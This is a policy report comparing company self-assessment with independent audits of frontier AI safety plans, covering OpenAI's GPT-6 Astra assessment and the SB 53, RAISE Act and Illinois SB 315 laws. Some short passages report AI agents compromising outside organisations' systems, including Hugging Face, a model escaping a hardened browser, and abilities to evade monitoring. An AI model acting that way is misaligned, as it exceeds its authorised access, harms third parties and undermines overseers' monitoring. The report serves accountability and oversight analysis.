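# Independent Audits and Company Self-Assessment of AI Safety Plans

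## What safety plans, self-assessments and audits are

A safety plan is a public document in which an AI developer sets out how it will assess and reduce the most severe risks from its models, such as help with biological weapons or large-scale cyberattacks. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, and other leading developers have their own. The early plans were voluntary. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act have since built on them, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI. US state laws call the plan a "frontier AI framework". Their heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million.

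In most cases the developer itself judges how risky its models are and whether it has kept to its safety plan, which is called a self-assessment. In a third-party audit, an outside body gathers evidence and reports a conclusion based on stated criteria. Bogen (2025) found in *Assessing AI* that people in the field often use "auditing", "evaluation" and "assurance" interchangeably, which leads them to expect different things from the same exercise.

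### What a safety plan contains

Plans usually start from capability thresholds, which describe things a model might be able to do that would call for stronger protection. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a "High" and a "Critical" threshold in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. A model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it gives a novice meaningfully more help in making a known biological or chemical threat than the tools of 2021 did. It reaches Critical if, for example, it lets an expert develop a dangerous new threat.

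A threshold of this sort is described in words, so the developer needs evaluations to tell whether a model has crossed it. An evaluation measures what a model can do or tends to do. Its results can inform an audit, but an evaluation is not itself an audit. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" in advance, which are test scores that indicate a model may have crossed the threshold.

The rest of the plan describes the safeguards and security controls the company then applies. Safeguards limit misuse and misbehaviour. They include training the model to refuse harmful requests, filters that scan requests and answers, bans, and restricted access to the riskiest abilities. Security controls protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, from theft. OpenAI requires sufficient safeguards before it releases a High model, and also during development for a Critical one.

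A company also has to assign responsibility for safety decisions. OpenAI's leadership appoints an internal Safety Advisory Group, which makes recommendations. The chief executive or a delegate decides, with or without the group's advice, and the board can reverse the decision. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), staff experts draft a Risk Report every three to six months and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" then decide whether the assessment is adequate.

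Developers revise their safety plans and may have more than one document, which complicates audits. Anthropic brought five versions of its plan into effect between February and July 2026. It also handles its duties under SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks, and OpenAI (2026) has published a Frontier Governance Framework for legal requirements alongside its older plan. An audit under a state law may therefore cover a different document from the one the public knows best.

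### One self-assessment, from test to release

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, describes the usual process as having two stages. Internal teams first assess whether a model crosses a threshold. If it does, they assess whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough to go ahead. OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 illustrates both stages.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports four tests for the High threshold in biology. One consisted of 322 questions on troubleshooting virology experiments. OpenAI had set the mark at 31%, its estimate of what an expert at the 80th percentile would score, and Astra scored 55.78%. On a test of repairing faulty lab protocols, Astra scored 41.36% against a mark of 54%. On a test of hands-on lab knowledge, it scored 63.33% against a mark of 80%, but it had refused many of the questions. OpenAI then counted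 every refusal as a correct answer, to avoid underestimating the model, which raised the score to 90%. OpenAI concluded that Astra had passed three of the four marks and, as a precaution, treated it as High.

Astra crossed none of the four thresholds for the Critical level in biology. OpenAI acknowledged that three of these thresholds were difficult to set, and it relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts to set them.

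The cybersecurity assessment had the opposite result. Astra scored 100% on a public test built from 41 known flaws in a JavaScript engine. OpenAI suspected that the model's training data had included some of those flaws, so it built a second test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws while taking that test. In expert-led trials, Astra also broke out of a hardened browser. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that Astra might be Critical. By 1 September, OpenAI had decided that Astra was Critical, the first model to get that rating.

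OpenAI's April 2025 plan requires the company at this point to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks after a separate incident, in which AI agents taking a cyber test compromised another organisation's systems. It then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls and restarted a large training run on 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also announced that the company would revise the plan. A compliance auditor would have to decide whether pausing some work and continuing the rest met the commitment to halt, whereas in a self-assessment the company makes that decision itself.

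The second stage covered safeguards. On tests designed to trick a model into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for its predecessor. OpenAI added monitoring that can stop a model's unauthorised actions, and limited who could use the most advanced cyber abilities. Under the plan, staff gather such evidence into a Safeguards Report, the advisory group judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision. Two days before release, OpenAI said it believed the safeguards met that standard.

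Outside organizations helped test Astra. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, measured its biological abilities, and the security firm Irregular tested its cyber skills. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring. The institute had too little time for some of its tests and made no claim about how well people could monitor the model overall. OpenAI itself concluded that the safeguards were sufficient for release.

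### Four kinds of check

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technology and claims, in order to give assurance that information is accurate or that the organisation is meeting a standard.

In an internal audit, a company's own staff check whether the company did what it promised. Ideally, these staff did not do the work under review. Anthropic's review of its first year under its safety plan is an example. In a log of changes to the plan, Anthropic (2026) lists the shortfalls it found, including a round of evaluations that finished three days late and some tests that lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Anthropic also judged that each shortfall posed minimal risk.

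An outside evaluation is a measurement by people who do not work for the developer. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes outsiders who check the developer's own tests from those who attack the model with methods they choose themselves. Some outsiders only lend expertise or extra hands, which is useful but hardly a check. In a forum post, Buck, a writer from the AI safety group Redwood, makes a sharper distinction between producing facts and analysing evidence. A team that measures whether a model can help with a cyberattack produces a fact, while judging whether the conclusion of a company's risk report follows is a different job that may call for other skills.

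Audits in the strict sense belong mostly to that second job, and there are two kinds. A compliance audit checks whether the company kept the commitments in its plan. An adequacy audit assesses whether the plan and the safeguards are good enough for the risk. Anthropic's policy separates the two. About once a year, the company commissions a third party to review whether it followed the main procedures, with a focus on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". It is also working towards having outside experts publish their views on the reasoning in its Risk Reports and on the level of risk. The policy requires this expert review only in certain cases, such as a heavily redacted report on a model that can automate AI research.

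To illustrate the differences, suppose a safety plan contains this promise: "Before we release a model that scores above 50% on our virology test, we will show that our filters block at least 95% of dangerous requests, and our safety officer will sign a report confirming it." The company then releases a model that scored 62%. The filters blocked 96% of dangerous requests in the company's own tests, and the officer signed the report the day after the release.

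| Check | Question about the clause | What it might find |
|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | Do our controls make this happen every time? | The release system lets a launch go ahead without the signature. |
| Outside evaluation | How much do the filters block when we attack them our own way? | 80%, with tricks the company had not tried. |
| Compliance audit | Did the company do each thing it promised, in the promised order? | Both scores match the records; the signature came a day late. |
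| Adequacy audit | Is 95% enough, and is this test the right trigger? | A patient attacker can keep asking until one request gets through. |

The last finding is based on arithmetic. If every attempt had an independent 95% chance of being blocked, a person who tried 20 times would get at least one dangerous answer about 64% of the time (1 − 0.95^20). Real attempts are not independent, and the company may ban the account after the third try, so an adequacy auditor would need to examine both. A compliance auditor could do flawless work and report one late signature without ever considering whether repeated attempts would succeed.

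### Criteria, evidence and the auditor's opinion

Every audit needs audit criteria, the standard against which the auditor judges. These can be the company's own plan, a law or a technical standard from an outside body. ISAE 3000, the international standard accountants use for assurance on matters other than past financial statements, requires criteria to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. An auditor can directly check a commitment to "block at least 95% of requests in the following test", but with "sufficiently minimize the risk", the auditor must decide what is sufficient or accept the company's reading.

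Evidence is what the auditor gathers to compare practice with the criteria, such as documents, interviews, system logs and rerun tests. The auditor then gives an opinion. In accounting, an unqualified or "clean" opinion means the auditor found that the subject met the criteria in all material respects, that is, those large enough to affect a reader's decisions. A qualified opinion means the subject met the criteria except for a particular problem. An adverse opinion means the problems affect the subject as a whole. If auditors cannot get enough evidence to judge, they disclaim an opinion.

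Opinions also differ in their assurance level, which is how much confidence they deserve. Accountants use two levels. For reasonable assurance, the auditor collects enough evidence to reduce the chance of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, and states the conclusion positively, for example "in our opinion, the company complied." This assurance is high but never absolute, and investors get it from the audit of a company's annual accounts. For limited assurance, the auditor does less, mostly asking questions and looking for inconsistencies, and states the conclusion negatively, for example "nothing came to our attention to suggest that the company did not comply." Reviews of quarterly accounts commonly give limited assurance.

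For the invented clause, an auditor giving limited assurance might read the signed report, interview the safety officer and look for inconsistencies. An auditor giving reasonable assurance would also want the release logs and raw test results, and would probably rerun a sample of the filter tests. Brundage and colleagues propose a separate scale for AI, with four AI Assurance Levels. Both scales describe confidence in the auditor's answer, whatever the question, so a company can get reasonable assurance that it followed a weak plan exactly.

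### The arrangement in dispute

The arrangement that divides people has three steps:

1. The developer writes its own safety plan.
2. The developer assesses its models and grades itself against that plan.
3. The developer hires an outside auditor to check whether it complied.

Illinois has put the third step into law with SB 315, which requires a yearly audit from 2028 at the earliest, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). In an auditee-pays model, the company selects and pays its auditor, as companies do for their financial accounts. One proposed alternative is the independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body, licensed and overseen by government, that checks developers against set requirements. Critics use the term "audit-washing" for a weak audit that makes a company look safer than the evidence shows.

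People hold four main positions on how AI safety plans should be checked. Some think self-assessment is enough for now if developers publish their plans and results, because developers know their models best and outsiders can criticise what they read. Others defend having companies hire auditors to check that they follow their own plans. They argue that this makes it harder for a company to break its promises quietly, and that it does not require a government to settle the technical standard first. A third group wants auditors to judge developers against standards the developers did not write, since a company can comply fully with a plan that requires too little. A fourth group wants the examiner to be a public inspector, or an auditor appointed by a public body, because a company should not choose who judges it.

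## The case for self-assessment with public disclosure

The first argument for self-assessment is that developers know their own models best. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the think tank Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that the companies have much of the relevant technical expertise. Developers also see things that few outsiders do. OpenAI, for example, distrusted Astra's perfect score on a public cybersecurity test because the test may have overlapped with the training data.

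Supporters also worry that legislators who act early may write poor methods into law, while those who wait may leave the public exposed. Singer and colleagues call this an evidence dilemma. They propose a law that makes companies produce evidence now so that legislators can write better rules later. Tests do become outdated quickly. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card on nine developers, models "increasingly saturated capability benchmarks" in the first half of 2026, meaning they scored too close to the maximum for the tests to tell them apart. If a 2024 law had required one of those benchmarks, companies might still have to run it.

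This objection is strongest against laws that prescribe particular tests or safeguards. It is weaker against audits that check whether a company followed its own plan, because the company can change its methods by revising the plan.

Supporters expect public scrutiny to do much of what an auditor would do. Journalists, researchers and rival developers can compare a developer's published plan with its conduct. The developer could lie about that conduct, but its own safety staff would know. A law can protect staff who report the lie, and can fine the developer for telling it.

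Federal policy in the United States is similar. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with the White House. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes it as a decision to stick with self-regulation. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes it as a positive step in many ways. The signatories promised to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, but the commitment is voluntary.

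### How SB 53 and the RAISE Act work

California's SB 53, which became law on 29 September 2025, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a plan for managing catastrophic risk (AGORA database of AI laws, *California SB 53*, 2025). The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

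California requires the plan to cover ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights and the use of outside assessors, but sets no minimum for any of them. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis prepared for the Assembly's vote in September, explains that developers need only state "whether and how" they assess and manage these risks. A plan stating that the developer uses no outside assessors would apparently comply.

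With each new model, the developer publishes a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it also sends the office a confidential summary of risks from models it uses internally.

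Employees who work on these risks can take concerns to the state's Attorney General. If an employee shows that making a report contributed to being punished, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or their compliance with their plans, but the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. Only the Attorney General can sue, for at most $1 million per violation. That is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to have these duties.

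A developer can also loosen its plan. It must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change, but no official has to approve either one.

New York's RAISE Act has much the same design. According to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), a press release from the bill's Senate sponsor, large developers must write, publish and comply with detailed plans. They must also review the plans every year and justify any change within 30 days.

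### How the audit clauses disappeared

California legislators first tried to require audits in 2024, with SB 1047. The bill would have required developers to assess their models' risks and put safeguards in place before release, subject to third-party auditing, according to *SB 53* (2025), a July analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. SB 1047 would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm.

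Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. According to an article on the legal site Lawfare, two of his objections were that it would restrict all applications of frontier AI alike and that it did not fit the pace of technological change. Neither objection is specific to the audits. Newsom then convened a group of experts, who published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) the following June and based its principles on "trust but verify".

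SB 53 had no audit requirement when it reached the Assembly committee in July 2025. The committee added one because the expert group had recommended third-party assessments. Starting in 2030, an outside auditor would have checked every year whether each large developer had complied with its own protocol. The committee chose 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow.

The clause lasted less than two months. Amendments on 5 September removed it, along with several other provisions that would have helped outsiders check a company's claims.

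| Subject | SB 53 in July and August 2025 | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audit | Yearly from 2030, against the developer's own protocol | None |
| Outside testers | Publish how much access they had, whether they were independent, and any limits on what they could disclose | Publish the extent of their involvement |
| Repeatable results | State how far outsiders could reproduce the risk assessments | No such duty |
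| Risks from internal use | Publish the assessments | Send confidential summaries to the state |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Duty towards the plan | Write, implement and publish it | Write, implement, comply with and publish it |

The enacted law is clearer than the July text in one respect, because it expressly requires developers to comply with their plans. But it gives the state no regular way to check whether they have.

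The September analysis lists the deletion of the audit clause but gives no reason for it and names no one who asked for it. Industry groups had pressed for a lighter bill, but none of the letters quoted in the analysis mentions the audit clause. In July the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill outright, while the California Chamber of Commerce and a coalition of technology trade groups opposed it unless legislators amended it. In September the Chamber and two of those groups thanked legislators for "meaningful improvements" but still objected to the fines and the 15-day deadline. Anthropic supported the amended bill and preferred its disclosure requirements to the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047.

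The bill that New York legislators passed in June 2025 required third-party audits and allowed fines of up to $30 million, according to eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul then reportedly threatened to veto it unless legislators replaced the whole text with California's. They reached a compromise, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, in which Hochul would sign the original bill and legislators would pass a second one that replaced much of it with California's language.

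New York's switch to California's text also changed the bill's definition of a "large developer." In June 2025 the term meant a developer that had spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). The version that the state Senate passed in January 2026 refers instead to annual revenue above $500 million, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was passed by Senate* (2026). California's law contained no audit requirement by then, so the switch alone could explain why New York's bill lost its audit requirement.

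Supporters of the original bill cite lobbying as the reason for the deletion. NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026) attributes it to negotiations with "heavy industry influence" but names no company. The sponsor's press release refers to millions of dollars that large technology firms spent lobbying against the bill as a whole.

### The checking role left to government

Both sides have drawn on the California expert group's report. The Assembly committee relied on it when adding audits to SB 53. After legislators removed the audits, Anthropic argued in a letter that the bill carried out the report's "trust but verify" approach through disclosure.

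Singer and colleagues propose that companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies verify the companies' claims about risks and about how well their practices work. Two contributors to their report, Singer and Phillips-Robins, had made a similar case a year earlier in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (2025), which presented SB 53 as a blueprint for transparency that generates evidence.

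SB 53 gives officials fewer tools than this reading suggests. The Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports and receives the summaries of internal risk, while the Attorney General receives whistleblower reports and can sue. The act itself does not authorise either office to inspect a company, test its models or appoint an examiner. Developers may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets or security. They must keep the unredacted information for five years, but the act sets out no procedure for officials to obtain it.

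*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by ARI, an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, concludes that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. The state has not planned for large-scale inspections. The September analysis puts the Office of Emergency Services' costs at perhaps a few million dollars a year, which would pay staff to read reports and compile statistics.

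Singer and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They call SB 53 a first step, and want California to build up its capacity for evaluation and ensure that companies report enough about serious incidents. Since finishing work on their report, one contributor has joined Anthropic, another has joined OpenAI, and a third has joined the Office of Emergency Services.

### What developers have done with their plans

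Some of the record supports the disclosure view. OpenAI rated Astra Critical although no outsider had forced it to. Anthropic disclosed its own late evaluations and weak tests, which outsiders would have struggled to discover. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller plans as legal deadlines in the US and EU approached, which suggests that a duty to publish changes what companies write down.

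The best-known evidence on the other side comes from the same study. WBUR's radio item *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (July 2026) reported that leading companies had backed away from some of their safety protocols. For the study, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to whistleblowing. They used public documents, news reports and a 35-question survey that five of the companies answered, with evidence up to 3 June 2026. Experts graded the areas they knew and weighted the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged the results.

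| Company | Winter 2025 grade | Summer 2026 grade | Summer 2026 score (A+ = 4.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 |

Four companies' grades fell and one rose, but the grades cover everything from privacy to military contracts, so they are not a count of broken promises. The institute had also added two indicators and a new reviewer since the winter. Its narrower finding, which made the headlines, is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened or dropped pledges to pause development on their own if their models came close to danger thresholds. Some of them now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Anthropic made its change in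 version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk, and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies that release their models' weights for others to adapt. These criticisms apply more to the grades than to the finding about pauses, which anyone can check by comparing the old and new versions of a company's plan.

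That comparison is possible only because the companies publish their plans, which counts in favour of disclosure. But publication did not stop them from loosening the pledges. In its letter supporting SB 53, Anthropic warned that without the law, companies might "dial back their own safety and disclosure programs in order to compete". SB 53 protects the disclosure, but it lets a company withdraw a pledge to pause as long as it publishes the change and a reason.

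Outsiders can also learn little from published documents about promises that a company breaks in private. The institute acknowledges that it could not verify individual companies' claims and had to assume their official reports were truthful.

OpenAI's plan called for a halt over Astra, but the company made only a partial pause, which falls somewhere between keeping the plan and changing it. Outsiders know about the pause because OpenAI told them. California can fine a developer for departing from its frontier AI framework, but OpenAI keeps a separate document for its legal duties, so the state might have had no say even if it thought the pause fell short.

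### Failures that outsiders found first

The disclosure view depends on companies reporting their own bad news, and OpenAI's critics say it has been slow to do so. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Turner, Scorah and Koch, 2026), an opinion article by people who support AI whistleblowers, lists several cases. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed its part only after Hugging Face announced the breach. Later reports described other incidents involving a German-language wiki, an Australian Medicare site and websites of US government agencies. The article alleges that in at least one case OpenAI kept quiet for weeks until outside investigators found out. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied, "We have not been as fast as we would have liked."

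SB 53 might not have required OpenAI to report such incidents. Under the enacted text, a loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The July version also covered property damage. If agents broke into a website and hurt nobody, the developer would have to report it only if it qualified on other grounds, for example if the model had deceived the company to evade its monitoring and had materially increased catastrophic risk.

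The case for disclosure relies on employees speaking up when their company stays silent. The Future of Life Institute found Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable as written, but judged that the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

According to Turner, Scorah and Koch, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers two days after its president signed the White House commitment. One of them had been a point of contact for an evaluator investigating the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The researchers dispute this and say they never dealt with outside parties beyond what their jobs required.

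SB 53 protects reports to the Attorney General, to federal authorities and to people inside the company with the power to act, but not reports to an outside evaluator. The July version of the bill would have barred developers from using contracts to stop evaluators from taking their own concerns to the Attorney General, but the enacted law has no such provision.

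## The case for hiring an auditor to check compliance with the company's own plan

Disclosure laws such as SB 53 do not assign anyone outside a company to check whether it followed its plan. Supporters of compliance audits want an outside auditor with access to internal records to check this every year. They argue that audits would expose broken promises, strengthen the position of safety staff and create paying work for auditors, without requiring a legislature to decide how safe a model must be.

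In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, a paper for GovAI, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) set out the case in detail. They call the exercise a "review" when a company volunteers for it, and mostly use "audit" for checks against legal duties, which tend to be more formal.

### What a yearly check could change

Homewood and colleagues expect outside reviews to make companies follow their safety plans more closely. They cite research from other fields in which employees performed better when they expected an audit, and they add that an outsider can notice lapses the company has overlooked. When the paper came out in May 2025, only Anthropic and G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, had committed to such reviews, so the size of the effect on AI developers is a guess.

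OpenAI's partial pause over Astra is the kind of decision an auditor might have changed. OpenAI's executives would have decided knowing that an outsider was going to write about whether their decision broke the plan, even if the auditor's report came months after the release.

That knowledge could also help safety staff win arguments inside the company. A safety officer who objects to a rushed test can point out that the auditor will ask for the results. Reviews can also help bad news reach company leaders. Homewood and colleagues note that employees may tell a reviewer about problems they have not shared with senior management, and that the board would generally receive a detailed report. Duball cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face breach. A compliance auditor would probably have picked up those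 concerns only if the plan had promised the checks that staff wanted and staff had felt free to talk.

Rival developers are another audience for published reviews. Some companies' plans define acceptable risk partly by what competitors have already released, so those companies need to know whether their rivals' safeguards exist. Homewood and colleagues argue that published reviews would give them better evidence than a rival's own word, and could ease the pressure to release untested models.

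California's short-lived audit clause would not have required audits until 2030, to give the industry time to grow. The argument against waiting is that the industry has little reason to grow until companies have to buy audits, because audit firms will not hire model-safety experts and develop methods for a service nobody orders. A compliance audit is also easier to start with than an adequacy audit, because the criteria already exist in the company's plan.

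Auditing against the company's own plan also avoids the evidence dilemma that Singer and colleagues described, because the state does not have to choose the tests. However, the company writes the criteria, which may be weak.

### What Illinois requires

Illinois was the first state to put the idea into law. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) dates the signing to 7 July. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) and Skadden both give 6 July, which fits the Daily Herald's report that Pritzker signed it on a Monday.

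The audit requirement applies to large frontier developers, using the same computing and revenue thresholds as California. The computing total includes fine-tuning and other later training, and the revenue total includes affiliates' revenue.

The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its main duties start later. From 2027, large developers must file a yearly disclosure statement with the state's emergency management agency, naming their owners and contacts, and pay a share of the cost of running the law. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. The audit duty begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer if that is later. In the final text, the one-year delay also applies to the duty to write, publish and follow a safety plan, although DLA Piper mentions it only for the audit.

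Illinois's plan and audit requirements start on the same day, so the first audits may cover little. An auditor who began work in January 2028 would have almost no compliance with the Illinois plan requirement to examine, although a company covered by California's law should have had a plan since 2026. The act requires developers to retain an auditor every year, but it doesn't specify what period the audit must cover or set a deadline for finishing it. Illinois residents might not see a first report until 2029.

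#### What the auditor examines

The auditor checks compliance with all of Section 10 of the act, not just the developer's safety plan. Section 10 requires the developer to have a plan that covers ten listed topics, follow it, review it yearly, publish risk summaries with each new model, send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use, and avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

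The rule on misleading statements could matter for a company like OpenAI if its promise to halt development is not in the document that covers its legal duties. Breaking the promise might not violate the Illinois plan requirement, but the auditor could examine a public claim that the company had kept it. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection are in other sections of the act, so the auditor does not have to check them directly.

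At the end, the auditor writes a report that describes:

- whether the developer "substantially complied", with any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommended improvements;
- the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether it has named senior people to put the plan into practice and given them enough power;
- how the auditor worked, what kinds of information it reviewed, who took part and what conflicts of interest they had.

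The lead auditor signs the report to certify the results. The item on internal controls goes furthest beyond a checklist. An auditor who examines controls should notice if the company kept every promise this year only by luck, or because one conscientious employee kept track of every deadline. But DLA Piper points out that the act does not define "internal controls", so auditors will have to decide how thoroughly to examine them.

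Auditors will also have to decide how much assurance to give. The Illinois act calls for audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". American accountants use "generally accepted auditing standards" to mean the rules for auditing financial statements. The act does not specify how those rules apply to a safety plan, or whether the audit should provide reasonable or limited assurance. One auditor could rerun the company's tests while another mostly interviewed staff, and both could argue that they had met the requirement.

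#### Who may audit, and what they may see

An auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by bringing in specialists. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither is allowed a financial interest in the other, and the fee must not depend on the result.

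The developer must give the auditor access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents it publishes. It may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These limits protect secrets but make it harder for the auditor to keep a record that others could later check.

Illinois also appears to give employees who talk to an auditor more protection than California does. SB 315 amends the state's general Whistleblower Act to bar retaliation against employees who disclose a violation of the new law in good faith, and the added clause does not limit whom they may tell. An auditor's interviews should be more useful if staff know they have this protection.

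#### Publication and penalties

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a copy of the report, and send the same copy to the emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The developer itself redacts the copy, and the act does not expressly give officials a right to the full text.

The Attorney General can sue a large developer that skips the audit, breaks its own plan, fails to publish a required document, makes a misleading statement or fails to report an incident. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Private citizens cannot sue under the act.

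### Who supported SB 315

The bill passed the Illinois Senate 52 to 5 on 22 May 2026, according to *Illinois advances AI safety bill with new oversight requirements* (2026). In Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*, Senator Edly-Allen calls it a bipartisan law that puts safeguards in place before "a preventable catastrophe occurs". Pritzker said that Congress and the president should pass similar legislation, and that many of them were "captive to special interests" that profit from no regulation.

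OpenAI's position is less clear. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, the company has endorsed as the basis for a national standard the approach that California, New York and Illinois share, and calls it "reverse federalism". Illinois added the audit to that approach, so OpenAI could welcome nearly identical rules in three states without wanting the audit.

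Apart from the five senators who voted no, the clearest resistance to laws like SB 315 comes from the federal government. Duball reports that Congress has tried before to override state AI rules, and that President Trump continues to oppose federal legislation. Because this opposition is to regulating AI in general, it is little evidence of whether compliance audits are a good idea.

### How a reviewer could do the work

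Illinois leaves the method largely to the auditor, so Homewood and colleagues' paper is useful for its practical guidance, which starts with who should do the review. The candidates include the Big Four accounting firms, evaluation groups such as METR and Apollo Research, consultancies, specialist AI auditors, security firms and law firms. Accountants know how to audit an organisation, and evaluation groups know how models behave. The paper's two more demanding versions of a review pair a Big Four firm with an evaluation group or with experts in the relevant field.

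The reviewer then needs evidence, which the paper sorts into four types. Structural information, such as the published plan and organisation chart, describes how the company intends to govern itself. Procedural information, such as internal reports and system documentation, describes how it puts those intentions into practice. Operational information comes from interviews and outside inquiries about what staff actually do. Technical information comes from the company's models, code and monitoring systems.

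Different types of evidence let a reviewer check different things. In the invented example from earlier, the company promised that its filters would block 95% of dangerous requests and that a safety officer would sign a report before release. A reviewer could confirm from structural information that the company has a safety officer, but would need the signed report and the release records to discover that the signature was late. The reviewer would need the raw test results or access to the filters to check whether they really blocked 96% of requests.

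The reviewer then compares what the company does with the plan. The simplest option is to use the plan as written, including its vague promises. The reviewer can instead turn the plan into a list of controls and check whether each is in place. For the invented promise, one control might be a release system that blocks a model's launch until the officer has signed. The last option is to rate how mature each process is. A company that improvises its filter tests before every launch would get a lower rating than one that follows a documented routine, even if both met the 95% mark.

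The paper combines these choices into three packages. Illinois's requirements fall between those of the lightest and fullest packages, except on publication, where Illinois requires more than either.

| Question | Minimalist review | Comprehensive review | Illinois audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews? | A Big Four firm | A Big Four firm with experts in the field | Any competent, financially separate party with access to safety experts |
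| What evidence? | Structural | All four types | Whatever is "reasonably necessary" |
| How to compare? | The plan as written | A full list of controls | Auditing standards, plus an assessment of internal controls |
| What becomes public? | The fact that a review took place | A summary report | A summary and the redacted report |
| What if the company fell short? | No delay to its work | Delay certain actions until it complies in key areas | No delay; the Attorney General may sue |
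| How often? | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every year |

The middle package adds a light list of controls, interviews with staff and a public statement of the overall result. Homewood and colleagues wrote for companies that volunteer, and a company can start with the minimalist version and do more later. A company that stays with the minimalist version tells the public only that an audit took place, which is close to what critics mean by audit-washing.

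#### The costs

The most serious risk of a review is to security. A reviewer who learns how a developer protects its model weights could leak that information or store it carelessly. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found third parties caused 247 security incidents at public companies between 2000 and 2020. In one case they describe, an insider at Amazon Web Services noticed a misconfiguration during a compliance review and later used it to access customer data at the bank Capital One.

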